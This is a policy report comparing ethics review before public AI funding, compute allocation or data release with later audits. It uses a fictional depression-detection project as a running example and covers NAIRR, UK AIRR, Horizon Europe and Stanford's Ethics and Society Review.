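# Safety review before or after public funding of AI: conditions on grants, compute and datasets compared with later audits

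## Public AI resources and the points at which safety can be checked

Governments support artificial intelligence research with grants, computing time, datasets and trained models, which together make up public AI infrastructure. The United States provides much of its infrastructure through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in 2024 with private companies as partners. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects, and it is now turning the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) reports a five-year, $35 million award to run the new operations centre.

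A government that gives AI projects funds, compute or data can look for harm before or after it does so. Prior review requires a project to complete an assessment of possible harm before it receives these resources. A later audit, done after the project receives them, checks what the project did, what it produced or whether its statements were true. Prior review depends on gates, which are points at which a funder withholds something the project needs until the project meets a condition.

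### An invented project and its gates

Suppose a university team wants to help crisis counsellors find people in distress. It plans to gather two million posts from public web forums, pay students to label them for signs of depression, and train a language model that scores new posts. The team wins a federal grant of $600,000 over three years. It then obtains a compute allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours on a publicly funded machine (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). In the project's last year, the team strips the usernames from the labelled posts and puts the posts and the finished model on the web for anyone to download.

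The details of this example, the forum project, are fictional, but its compute request is realistic. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) offers applicants, as an excellent example, a request for the same number of GPU-hours. That many GPU-hours would occupy all 80 H100 processors in Purdue University's Anvil AI, one of the pilot's machines, for 26 days. The possible harms are realistic too. An insurer could run the model on applicants' posts. A stranger could paste a sentence from the dataset into a search engine and find who wrote it. If the forums contain little writing in some dialect, the model may mistake ordinary speech in that dialect for illness.

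A grant reviewer reads a proposal that sets out the aims, methods, budget and staff. The team has not yet collected the posts and may not have chosen the forums, so nobody can test how easily the text would identify the people who wrote it. US rules on research with human subjects already allow agencies to fund proposals that have no definite plans for involving people, but nobody may take part in a project until an ethics board has approved it (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

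Here the funder can withhold money from the team and its university, which is decisive for most academic projects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, call funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage" in a university, which is why Stanford's Ethics and Society Review attaches its questions to grants. This leverage is limited because a team that one funder turns away can apply to another.

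A team's plans are firmer when it applies for computing time than when it applies for a grant. Michael and Middelkoop advise applicants to the NAIRR pilot to apply only when they can start using the resource immediately. Applicants have at most three pages to describe their models, datasets and software and show how they calculated the hours they request. A reviewer of the forum project could learn how many training runs the team plans and which data it will use, details the grant panel may not have had.

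Two or more reviewers then judge the request on six criteria: fit with the pilot's focus areas, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the resource, the team's experience and the estimate of hours. None of these criteria covers harm, but the closest requirement is a request to declare access restrictions, such as those on health information or export-controlled code. The NAIRR Pilot's 2026 slides show the same brief proposals and monthly peer review.

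The operator can withhold machine time from this team, but that affects a rich laboratory less because it can rent similar processors from a cloud company. However, a project uses its hours over as much as a year, so an operator with doubts could in principle stop it halfway.

The dataset release is the first point at which a reviewer can examine the material that might cause harm. A tester could search for the wording of a thousand forum posts and count how many of their authors can be found, or run the model on matched posts in different dialects. The reviewer can still only guess who will download the files and why.

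A refusal at this point withholds the dataset and model from everybody except the team, which already has them. The funder also has the least leverage now, because the team has spent the money and used the compute hours, and can post the files in minutes. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) cites the USENIX Security conference, whose organisers may reject a paper if its authors have not addressed the harm it could do. But the report warns that preprint archives, where authors post papers without waiting for a conference, offer less oversight. The NAIRR pilot also requires research projects to share their results openly, so a reviewer who blocked publication of the forum data would be working against a condition on which the team received its compute.

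Where the government owns the data, as with records from public hospitals, this check comes much earlier. An agency can refuse the team access before training starts. At that point it can inspect the dataset but not the model, which the team has not yet built.

A funder can also make a project pass several checks in sequence, an approach called stage-gating, as in British geoengineering research. Fondazione Bassetti (2013) recounts how an independent panel advised the UK Research Councils on whether SPICE, a project they were already supporting, should go ahead with its outdoor test, and under what conditions. *Programme oversight + governance*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a fuller version for its £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate. ARIA pays for no outdoor experiment until the team has consulted local people, obtained an independent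 environmental and legal assessment, and put its plan before a committee of outside experts. ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision and must publicly explain any departure from the committee's advice. Experiments qualify only if their effects fade within 24 hours or are fully reversible, a condition that is hard to meet for an AI model or dataset once others have copied it.

### Three kinds of later audit

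The word "audit" covers three jobs that need different evidence and different skills.

An audit of records and spending examines invoices, timesheets and attestations, which are signed statements that a project does or does not fall under some rule. The human-subjects rules allow for such audits by requiring universities to keep their ethics boards' records of a study for at least three years after it ends and to let federal officials inspect and copy them. An auditor could discover that the forum team had declared its data anonymous while keeping a list of usernames, but would not learn how the model treats dialects.

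An audit of use compares what the team did on the machine with what it said it would do. NAIRR projects must file progress reports and a final report. ACCESS, which allocates time on NSF-funded computers, has staff at the computing centres review progress and examines larger requests more closely. If the forum team had spent 20,000 of its hours on a face-recognition model, comparing the machine's logs with the request might expose it. Logs are better evidence of how long a job ran than of what it was for, so a team that trained a slightly different language model would probably escape notice.

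Once a dataset or model is public, others can audit it without the team's cooperation. In what Bernstein and colleagues call an algorithm audit, testers feed a system controlled inputs and compare its behaviour across groups of people. One such audit found that gender-recognition software was less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, and especially for women with dark skin. These audits can find faults that nobody predicted, but by then the product is already in circulation. What happens next depends on whether the funder still has anything to withhold. Under the human-subjects rules, for example, an agency may count a researcher's past failures to protect subjects against later applications.

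### How an institutional review board works

For decades, an institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, has had to approve university research on human subjects before it starts. The American system grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The Common Rule, the regulation that puts those principles into practice, dates from 1991, and federal agencies revised it heavily in 2017.

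The university first assures the government in writing that it will follow the rule. A researcher then submits a study plan and consent forms. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the university. Members with a conflicting interest stay out of the decision. The board must find that the study keeps risks to subjects low and reasonable relative to the benefits, selects people fairly, obtains their consent and protects their privacy. A majority of the members present can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse it with reasons. For work of minimal risk, one experienced member can approve the plan alone, but only the full board can refuse it.

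Until the university certifies the approval, the study may not begin and the researchers may not spend federal money on it. After approval, the board reviews riskier studies at least once a year, may send someone to observe, and can suspend a study that breaks its terms or does unexpected serious harm. Leaving aside how well boards perform these duties, the design combines approval before a study begins with some later checking, and ties both to public funding.

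### Why most AI research escapes the boards

The forum project would very likely not be reviewed under this system. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains data by dealing with that person, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Bernstein and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford's do not consider a study of an algorithm to be about a person. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on these rules, thinks this reading is mistaken. It argues in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that the drafters never meant boards to ask whether each piece of personal information is truly "about" someone.

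Winning that argument would change little for the forum team, because the rule also exempts the reuse of information that is publicly available or that the researcher records so that the people it describes can't readily be identified. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) confirms that research on non-identifiable data remains outside the rule, and notes commentators' concern that AI makes such data easier to trace back to people. SACHRP concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting the people in the data.

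A rough count suggests that few AI research projects go through an ethics review board. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read every paper from recent years of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, and found that about 9% had collected new data from people. Only about a quarter of those reported an independent ethics review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI), though others may have had one without reporting it.

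Suppose, though, that a conscientious board reviewed the forum project. SACHRP expects that boards would class most such work as minimal risk and waive consent. Under the rule, a board should also not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. An insurer's use of the model to screen applicants is such an effect. SACHRP thinks most boards would read this provision as excluding harms to groups, such as profiling. Yet boards may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, so they weigh the research's benefits to society without weighing these harms.

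There are reasons to keep the remit of ethics boards narrow. Researchers have long complained of over-reach, and a committee that is good at consent forms has no special skill in predicting insurance markets. The organisers of USENIX Security, quoted by Cranor and colleagues, do not expect boards to understand research in their field. However, Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* argues that the narrow remit unnecessarily restricts boards' moral responsibilities, and SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* urges boards to reduce risks to people whom research may hurt although they are not its subjects. The University of Washington has already widened its definition of a human subject, so that some AI work on de-identified data needs approval. SACHRP's advice on AI also asks HHS to weigh harms to groups when it decides which AI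 projects to fund, which would move the question from the ethics board to the grant decision.

### What "more effective" means

Whether a check on projects like this one works better before or after release depends first on what it is meant to achieve. The obvious measure is how much it reduces expected harm. A refusal reduces harm less than it seems to if the team finds money or compute elsewhere. The reduction has to be weighed against the hours reviewers and researchers spend and against delay, which under prior review also affects harmless projects. If one project in a hundred would do serious damage, reviewing all of them holds up the other ninety-nine. The effect on honesty also matters, because reviewers and auditors both rely on what researchers tell them, and a check can give researchers more or less reason to tell the truth.

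The comparison should also use existing merit review, ethics boards and conference rules as its baseline, and measure what a new check would add to them for the same projects and the same checking budget. Comparing a thorough review with a token audit would show only the effect of unequal funding.

Supporters of prior review argue that researchers should have to answer questions about harm before they have fixed their data and methods, while the funder can still withhold support. Supporters of later audit argue that nobody can judge a dataset or model that does not yet exist, so governments should release resources quickly, test the results, and penalise those who caused harm or lied. A third camp would combine the two, with light review for small projects, stricter review for large or risky ones, and random audits to check that the paperwork is accurate. The nearest precedent for this combined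 approach is US policy on dual-use research, which is life-science work whose results others could readily misuse.

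## What public AI programmes check today

The American and British programmes that give researchers AI computing time mainly check whether a project is eligible, well planned and ready to use the machine. British reviewers also consider ethics when a request is large. In 2023, a US government task force proposed that the national programme have ethics advisers and published civil-rights criteria, but it has neither. The European Union checks research grants more closely. Before it signs a contract, experts assess the project's ethics separately from its scientific quality.

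### The American plan of 2023

Congress ordered a task force of 12 experts from universities, government and private organisations to design NAIRR. The NAIRR Task Force spent a year and a half on the design and published it in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023).

They wanted an independent organisation to run the resource, advised by an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people. The board would include specialists in privacy, civil rights and ethics, and people from user and advocacy groups. It would evaluate how award-holders used the computers and data, judge whether the datasets on offer were fair, and deal with complaints.

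The board would have had no power to refuse a project, and the Task Force required it to meet only twice a year, so it probably could not have read hundreds of applications. Its main influence would have come through rules. The Task Force wanted the operator and the board to write and publish criteria for judging research proposals by their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. An applicant such as the forum team could have read in advance how reviewers would treat a model that scores strangers for depression.

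The Task Force also proposed that the operator vet every dataset before adding it to the resource, with stricter standards where people were likely to use the data in ways that raised concerns about privacy or civil rights. The operator would quarantine datasets with legal, ethical or discriminatory problems, and keep an archive of retired ones so that researchers could study their faults. Quarantine works only for data that the operator hosts, so if the forum team posted its files on its own website, the operator could not withdraw them.

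The plan would have required every user to complete training on rights and responsibilities before getting access, and to repeat it each year. It also provided for later checks. A public register would list each project's team, data, methods and expected results, so outsiders could compare what a team promised with what it released. The operator would also set up a confidential channel for concerns and a procedure for handling breaches of its ethics policy.

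The Task Force recommended stricter review for larger requests. Staff would check start-up requests, worth about $1,000 of computing time and storage, and answer in under two weeks. Expert panels would meet every three months to judge bigger ones. Larger requests would need more paperwork on the science, the funding and the estimated computing needs, but the Task Force did not propose a stricter ethics review for them, an idea that others have since taken up. Size would be a poor guide to harm in the forum project, because publishing the posts would expose the people who wrote them just as much if the team had trained its model on $1,000 of computing time.

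### What the NAIRR pilot asks

The NAIRR Pilot's first call, issued in 2024, gave priority to research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing AI systems, controlling bias and protecting models from attack. But applicants did not have to show that their own projects were safe or address possible bias in their own models.

Later calls covered more subjects. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a notice from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US government computing centre, lists AI safety among 13 focus areas, along with cancer treatment and farming. By January 2026 the list had shrunk to six, and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) puts interpretability, security and trust in the same item as AI methods for scientific discovery.

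Larger or more complex requests may get more than the minimum of two peer reviewers. After peer review, a committee with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources matches successful projects to machines, and may change the amount awarded or the machine. This gives suppliers a chance to see what they will be hosting, but the committee's job is to fit projects to machines. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask for the companies not to see them. Applicants hear the outcome within three months and need another one to three weeks to get started.

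The NAIRR Pilot (2025) introduced a faster start-up option for small requests, which gives a team a capped amount of one resource for up to three months. The team fills in an online form, can add a one-page document, and gets an answer within two weeks. This is close to what the Task Force recommended. The Task Force also wanted caps on larger requests, but in 2024 the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated that there was no defined upper limit.

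The pilot leaves privacy and security to each supplier, so protection varies from machine to machine. Some federal centres restrict access by citizenship, so applicants for their machines must list their team members' citizenship. The pilot also includes a secure computing environment for statistical analysis of federal data. It resembles the secure zone the Task Force wanted, where staff would also have checked results before they left the system. The forum team would have no reason to use it, since the team's data come from public websites.

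In its first call, the pilot asked for updates of about two paragraphs after one month and three months, and a three-page final report. It also posts each project's title and abstract on its website. The public register in the 2023 plan would have been much more detailed, naming the data and methods. NSF could learn from a two-paragraph update that the forum project is running late, but probably not that the model misreads a dialect.

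### What survives in the permanent programme

In September 2025 NSF invited bids for a centre to run the long-term programme. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center won and will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million, or $7 million a year. The Task Force had estimated that its operator would need $55 million to $65 million a year. The two figures cover different jobs, because separate teams will keep handling requests and user support at first.

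The call for bids, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), kept several of the Task Force's ideas in a reduced form:

- The centre must set security requirements for users, partners and resources. NSF asks its leaders for experience in cybersecurity and research security, but not in ethics or privacy.
- The centre must help decide which datasets to include. NSF's examples of criteria are metadata standards, documentation and use cases. It adds "other criteria", which leaves room for a privacy test without requiring one.
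- A User Forum with its own elected chair replaces the User Committee.
- The centre must measure its performance. NSF suggests counting users, students, patents, start-ups and conference papers, but not complaints or harmful results.
- NSF "may" pay for an outside evaluator or form an advisory board, where the Task Force had budgeted $5 million a year for evaluation.

NSF dropped the Ethics Advisory Board, the privacy and civil-rights criteria, the quarantine for datasets and the yearly training. It gave no reasons, though it described the centre as "lean" and cited the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which had recommended the centre. Money may explain the loss of a board with its own staff support, but a page of criteria and an extra question on the application form would cost very little.

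The centre could still restore some of this. It must give NSF a plan for handling requests within 12 months of the award, around September 2027, and NSF will review its performance after 24 months. However, when NSF announced the award in September 2026, it listed the centre's duties in some detail, from running the web portal to training users, and did not include ethics review.

### NSF grants and section 10343

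The forum team also needs its $600,000 grant, which NSF judges by a separate process. Usually three to ten outside experts read a proposal, and NSF tries to give an answer within six months. The experts assess the proposal's intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. A reviewer who worried about insurers using the forum model could say so under broader impacts, but NSF does not ask reviewers to look for harm.

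Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, gave NSF two years to revise its proposal instructions. Applicants would have to address ethical and societal considerations, which could include foreseeable risks to society and ways to reduce them, and reviewers would have to evaluate their answers. NSF asked the public for advice in 2023. Yet in its September 2025 call for proposals, more than a year after the deadline, the two general criteria and the five questions that explain them still cover benefits, originality, planning, qualifications and resources, but not risk. NSF may have requested such a statement elsewhere in its general guide for applicants, but the law also requires reviewers to evaluate the answers, and these criteria do not tell them to.

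The volume of proposals may be one obstacle to reviewing them for risk. NSF receives about 55,000 a year and funds about 11,000. If reviewers considered risk only in proposals that NSF was about to fund, they would read about a fifth as many statements, but applicants whose proposals were rejected would get no comments on risk.

NSF is stricter about reports. Researchers must file a report each year, then a final report and a public summary within 120 days of the grant's end. If they do not, NSF holds up further payments and any other proposals from the same project leaders. NSF can apply this penalty without an audit because a missing report is easy to spot. The penalty gives the forum team a strong reason to file on time, but not to write about what went wrong.

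### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British government offers free time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, through its AI Research Resource (AIRR). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, handles applications with the government's business and science department. The checks depend on the application route.

The entry route, called Gateway, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of staff reviews each application and successful applicants get access after about a month. The reviewer asks whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and how it supports government policy. As in the first American call, ethics is a possible research topic but not a selection criterion. When good applications request more hours than are available, UKRI chooses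 partly at random and favours newcomers.

Small and medium-sized companies can ask for twice as much compute through the Rapid Access route and wait half as long, at most two weeks. According to UKRI's separate notice for this route, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, staff check whether the project is in scope, whether the computer would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the applicant's compliance information. UKRI designed the route to let companies respond quickly to market opportunities.

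Applicants first face a question about ethics when they request 50,000 GPU-hours, the amount the forum team needs. Under UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route* (2025), which closed in January 2026, two reviewers from the AI and supercomputing community assessed whether applicants had identified the ethical issues in their work and planned how to manage them. The route also had a stage-gate. Teams that had not already used a Gateway award had to spend their first month showing that their plans were feasible before UKRI released the full hours. UKRI used this gate only for technical questions, but it could also use it to hold back hours until a team had tested its model on different dialects.

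The forum team could avoid the ethics question by splitting its work. UKRI lets a researcher submit any number of Gateway applications if each one stands alone, and a project that has used over 90% of its hours can request 50% more. Four awards with these top-ups would total 60,000 hours. But the team would have to present its training runs as separate projects and win four times in a scheme that prefers new users, so splitting would be slow and might fail. Probably only a team that expected trouble from reviewers would be tempted to try it.

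UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project for its largest awards. Ethics or responsible research was one of four criteria, alongside fit and credibility, ambition, and proof that the team needed more computing power. *AIRR compute opportunity*, an earlier call for scientific projects that closed in December 2025, also included ethics among its criteria, but UKRI appointed independent experts to judge it. In the 2026 call, applicants reviewed up to five of one another's proposals each, and anyone who failed to return the reviews on time lost their own application.

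Applicants chosen for their plans to use a supercomputer may know little about research ethics, and their views on it affect the scores less than they should. Under UKRI's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), reviewers give a single rating of one to five stars for all four criteria together. Three stars, or "good", means that a proposal meets most of the criteria acceptably. A strong scientific proposal with a careless answer on ethics could therefore still be rated good, and UKRI can then award hours to proposals in the middle group partly by lottery. UKRI advises reviewers to comment on every criterion and passes the comments to applicants unedited, so the forum team might still learn of a problem it had missed.

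This kind of ethics review adds almost no time, because reviewers do it while they judge the science. The first projects in the 2026 call could start on 24 August, a little over five weeks after the call closed on 17 July.

### British rules after the award

Users of Isambard-AI sign a contract with the University of Bristol, which runs it. Under the university's *Access Terms*, they may use the machine only for the project they described. They may not use it for illegal or immoral purposes, or take data from a database without its owner's explicit or implied permission. The university can demand information to check that a user is complying. It can suspend access, stop a running program, and close accounts after a serious breach.

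These powers would allow a real audit of use, and they cover some of the forum project's problems. If a forum's owner had forbidden copying, the team's dataset might breach the rule on permission. The university would have more trouble acting on a model that misjudges a dialect, because that is a fault in honest work, not misuse of the machine. An auditor would also find some terms hard to apply. For example, the university bans all commercial use, yet UKRI's Rapid Access route exists to help companies develop products before they go on sale.

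UKRI's grant to the university for the machine, reproduced in part in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, sets a stronger condition. It requires approval from the relevant body before any work that needs ethics approval begins. The grant also lets UKRI inspect financial records and carry out periodic reviews. But it defines the project as buying the computer, running it and managing access to it, and expressly excludes the research that users do on it. The duty to get ethics approval therefore falls on the university as operator, not on the forum team.

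If the forum team also had a UKRI research grant, its university would have to follow UKRI's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Grant* (2024) and make sure the project met all applicable ethical, legal and regulatory requirements. This leaves the question to existing rules and ethics boards, which have the gaps described earlier. UKRI's clearest threats are in its rules on sanctions, national security and export controls, where it warns that it will suspend a grant immediately after a breach and may ask for the money back.

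### Horizon Europe and EuroHPC

Ethics is a separate decision in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Article 19 of the programme's regulation sets out the steps for that decision.

1. Applicants assess their own proposal. They go through a list of ethics issues, which includes research on people, personal data and artificial intelligence, and explain how they will deal with any that apply.
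2. After other experts have judged the science, ethics experts screen the proposals that are in line for funding. They can clear a proposal or attach conditions.
3. Proposals with serious or complex issues go to a fuller ethics assessment. Research on human embryos or embryonic stem cells always does.
4. The European Commission can check during the project whether researchers are keeping to the conditions. It can reject a proposal or end a project that does not meet the ethics requirements.

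The forum team would have to declare that it was using personal data about people's mental health and developing an AI system. Experts would probably attach conditions, such as a plan for protecting the authors' identities, and could require the team to meet some of them before signing the contract. This review is a full gate, but it still depends on what applicants declare and what experts can foresee from a proposal.

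The EU normally allows up to eight months between the deadline for proposals and signing a contract, and the ethics appraisal has to fit within that time. This schedule suits a grant that will last several years better than a request for a few weeks of computing.

In 2025 EuroHPC, the joint European body that buys and runs supercomputers, opened its AI Factories to companies through three access modes called Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. AI Factories are supercomputing centres with support services for AI developers. EuroHPC reviews small requests in days, while the largest scientific requests go through months of peer review. Users have to file a final report.

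The table compares the 2023 American plan with four processes that governments have used. The column on small British awards covers the Gateway and Rapid Access routes.

| | NAIRR plan (2023) | NAIRR pilot | UK small awards | UK open access call (2026) | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merit** | Staff for small requests, expert panels for large ones | Two or more peer reviewers | One staff member | Fellow applicants | Outside experts |
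| **Eligibility** | Mainly US academic, non-profit and small-business users | US-based teams that share results openly | UK researchers and companies | UK researchers and companies | Mostly teams from three or more countries |
| **Security** | Open and secure zones | Set by each supplier | Compliance details, not scored | Security details, not scored | Separate security appraisal |
| **Harm review** | Published privacy and civil-rights criteria | No criterion | No ethics criterion | One of four criteria under a single score | Separate ethics appraisal |
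| **Reporting** | Public project register | Progress and final reports | Useful results made public (Isambard-AI) | Useful results made public | Regular and final reports |
| **Audit** | Ethics board evaluates use and handles complaints | None in the calls for proposals | Operator can demand information and suspend access (Isambard-AI) | Same powers for the operator | Ethics checks and financial audits |
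| **Time** | Under two weeks for small requests, quarterly panels for large ones | Two weeks for start-ups, otherwise up to three months | Two weeks to about a month | About five weeks from deadline to first start | Normally up to eight months |

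## The case for review before funds, compute or data are released

Supporters of prior review want public AI funders to resolve a project's ethical issues before paying for it, as Horizon Europe does. They argue that the funder has leverage at that stage and plans can still be changed, that a condition on funding reaches researchers who would never volunteer for a review, and that the public should not pay for harm a funder could have prevented.

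The fullest evidence comes from Stanford University. Since 2020, its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has released AI grants only after researchers complete the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). In this review, a panel of professors questions them about the harm their work could do outside the laboratory.

### Why the check should come before the money

Most AI research never reaches an ethics board, so a grant is one of the few points at which a university can require researchers to consider harm. A grant condition binds people who would ignore a guideline, and it needs no new law. Bernstein and colleagues, who founded the ESR, suggest that companies might similarly attach a review to requests for interns or permanent staff.

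The timing of a review matters because a team's data, model, tests and advisers are hard to change once chosen. Even under the ESR, one Stanford researcher said, the panel raised problems with data collection after the project had already collected its data. If a reviewer asks the forum team about dialects before it gathers any posts, the team can choose different forums. If the reviewer asks at publication, the team may only be able to add a warning label, unless it pays students to label a new batch of posts.

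Checklists and drop-in ethics sessions mostly attract people who already care about ethics. In a letter advising NSF, Stanford HAI (2024) calls this self-selection bias and proposes fixing it by making review a condition of funding. The first-year evaluation of the ESR offers some support. About 92% of the researchers interviewed had never been through a structured ethics review of this kind, and only three of the 16 mentioned ethical issues beyond those that an IRB covers. Among survey respondents whose projects had passed without further questions, 37% would repeat the process only if a funder required it, so a voluntary scheme would lose them.

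Gardner, Smith and colleagues (2021) also argue, in *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI*, that public funders waste the grant, and may have to answer for the damage, when they pay for a harmful system. They cite West Midlands Police, which in 2020 took the advice of its own ethics committee and suspended a system for predicting serious violence. The system was part of a £10 million project funded by the Home Office. An earlier review would have saved money only if the faults had been visible in the proposal. The case for early review is stronger when finding a fault later would not help, as when strangers have already copied a dataset.

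### How Stanford's review works

HAI runs two grant competitions, one for a few large projects and one for many smaller "seed" projects. Every applicant adds a two-part statement to the proposal, usually about a page long. In the first part, the team describes the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, it names principles that researchers in its field should follow to reduce those risks, and explains how its own design follows them. For example, a team that fears its healthcare algorithm will serve Black patients badly might propose that developers test all such algorithms on under-represented groups, then say how it will gather the data to do so. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

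HAI judges academic merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to fund, so nobody spends time reviewing the ethics of projects that will not be funded. Members of the first panel came from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows its field and one who brings a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned). The researchers see the comments but not the scores, which the chairs use to decide which proposals the whole panel should discuss.

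After that discussion, the panel either recommends a project for funding or asks the team to respond to its comments. The first comments are anonymous, to protect relations between colleagues. The chairs handle the correspondence, passing each reply to the panellists and arranging a meeting if emails are not resolving the issues. When the exchange ends, the ESR sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the funds.

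The panel can recommend against a grant, but the founders regard this as a last resort, and HAI makes the final decision. Under a later version of the form, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, HAI's leaders also decide when the panel and the researchers cannot agree. So researchers must complete the process to get their money, but they do not need the panel's approval.

The founders were also arranging for researchers to add a short update on their ESR statement to the annual report that HAI already required, so that the panel could respond if a project had changed.

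### An AI tutor before the panel

Six professors of computer science, education and psychology applied for a large grant to build AI tutoring systems and test them online and in schools. In their statement, they promised that the tools would help teachers achieve more and that they would use fully automatic teaching only where no human was available.

The panel replied by asking what in the design would make the system help teachers rather than replace them, how the team would recruit students from varied backgrounds for its data, and what the system would learn to maximise. If the designers reward the system for keeping students engaged over the long term, it can raise its score by concentrating on those who are likely to stay anyway. Students from poorer families, who drop out more often, would then get less help, even though nobody intended it.

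On jobs, the team cited research that put teachers among the workers AI is least likely to displace, and committed to designing every system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room. On data, it put a specialist in inclusive education in charge and promised to test how well the system worked for different groups. On the third question, it said that solving this problem was one of the aims of the research, and it promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers and passed the project.

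Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An inspector could see whether the software works without a teacher present, but the promise to "consult experts" doesn't specify how much consultation is required. The panel did not require the tutor to achieve any particular result for students at risk of dropping out. Bernstein and colleagues follow the case only as far as its approval, so the case shows that the review produced commitments, but not whether students benefited.

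In another case the panel accepted a weaker commitment from a team that wanted to build sensors to detect stress at work. The team's statement recognised that oppressive employers might use the sensors to watch staff. When the panel pressed for specific safeguards, the researchers explained how they would protect their own data, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They then promised that every paper from the project would describe the design's privacy features and explain why they mattered. The panel thought this was in proportion to the risk, though the promise would not bind a manufacturer that copied the sensor without those features.

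The review had more effect on a later project. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers planned an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. While reading the examples in the ESR's instructions, they realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel urged them to go further. After consulting federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, they decided that existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR for help. This led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

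The review of a cancer diagnosis project raised the concern that insurers might use the tool to deny claims, so the forum team would probably have faced a similar question about its depression model.

### What the first-year evaluation found

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The panel sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. Negotiation may have fixed every serious problem, or the panel may have been reluctant to reject proposals. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects.

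The written record is the most solid part of the evaluation. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned, including in 18 of the 25 projects they passed without asking for a reply. Researchers wrote most often about whether their data represented everyone (18 statements). Panellists most often raised harm to particular groups (11 projects), which seven of the researchers' statements mentioned. A second person recoded a sample of the texts and agreed closely with the first. The panel therefore added to what researchers wrote on their own, but the counts do not measure how likely or serious the added risks were.

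The evaluators then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects (66%) replied. Of those who replied, 58% felt that the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again, though some only if they had to. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, give 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 77% for the first figure and 87% to 100% for the second.

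Those intervals account for the small sample but not for which projects chose to answer. If 58% of the 23 projects that answered changed and none of the 12 others did, the true share would be 38%. If all 12 did, it would be 72%. The survey also left out the six large grants, where the panel intervened most.

Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a smaller effect than the survey does. Four named a concrete change they had made, and one of these was considering rebuilding a whole project around privacy. Six said it was too early to point to a change but expected the experience to shape their work. Five saw no effect. The sixteenth was the researcher who had already collected the data.

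The evaluation cannot show that the ESR caused the changes. It had no baseline, because nobody asked the researchers about their attitudes and plans beforehand, and no control group of similar projects that went without review. A few participants had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR, and they were presumably more receptive than most. All the evidence on design changes is self-reported, and the ESR's founders ran the study, although they brought in outsiders to do the interviews.

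Nobody measured harm either. The nearest figure is about reputation, with 73% of respondents thinking the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. A funder could better test whether review reduces harm by giving full panel review to a random half of its successful applicants and a statement form to the rest, then auditing the models both groups produced.

### Growth since the first year

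By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds. Stanford HAI reported how often the reviews raised each of the main risks:

| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening inequality | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the model or tool | 34% |
| Excluding affected communities | 26% |
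| Mistakes by users | 23% |

These are the shares of projects for which reviewers or researchers recorded a risk, so they reflect concerns, not how often harm occurs. If most projects are flagged for bias and misuse, the flags would not help a funder decide which projects need a closer look. The concern scores might help, but Stanford HAI did not report them.

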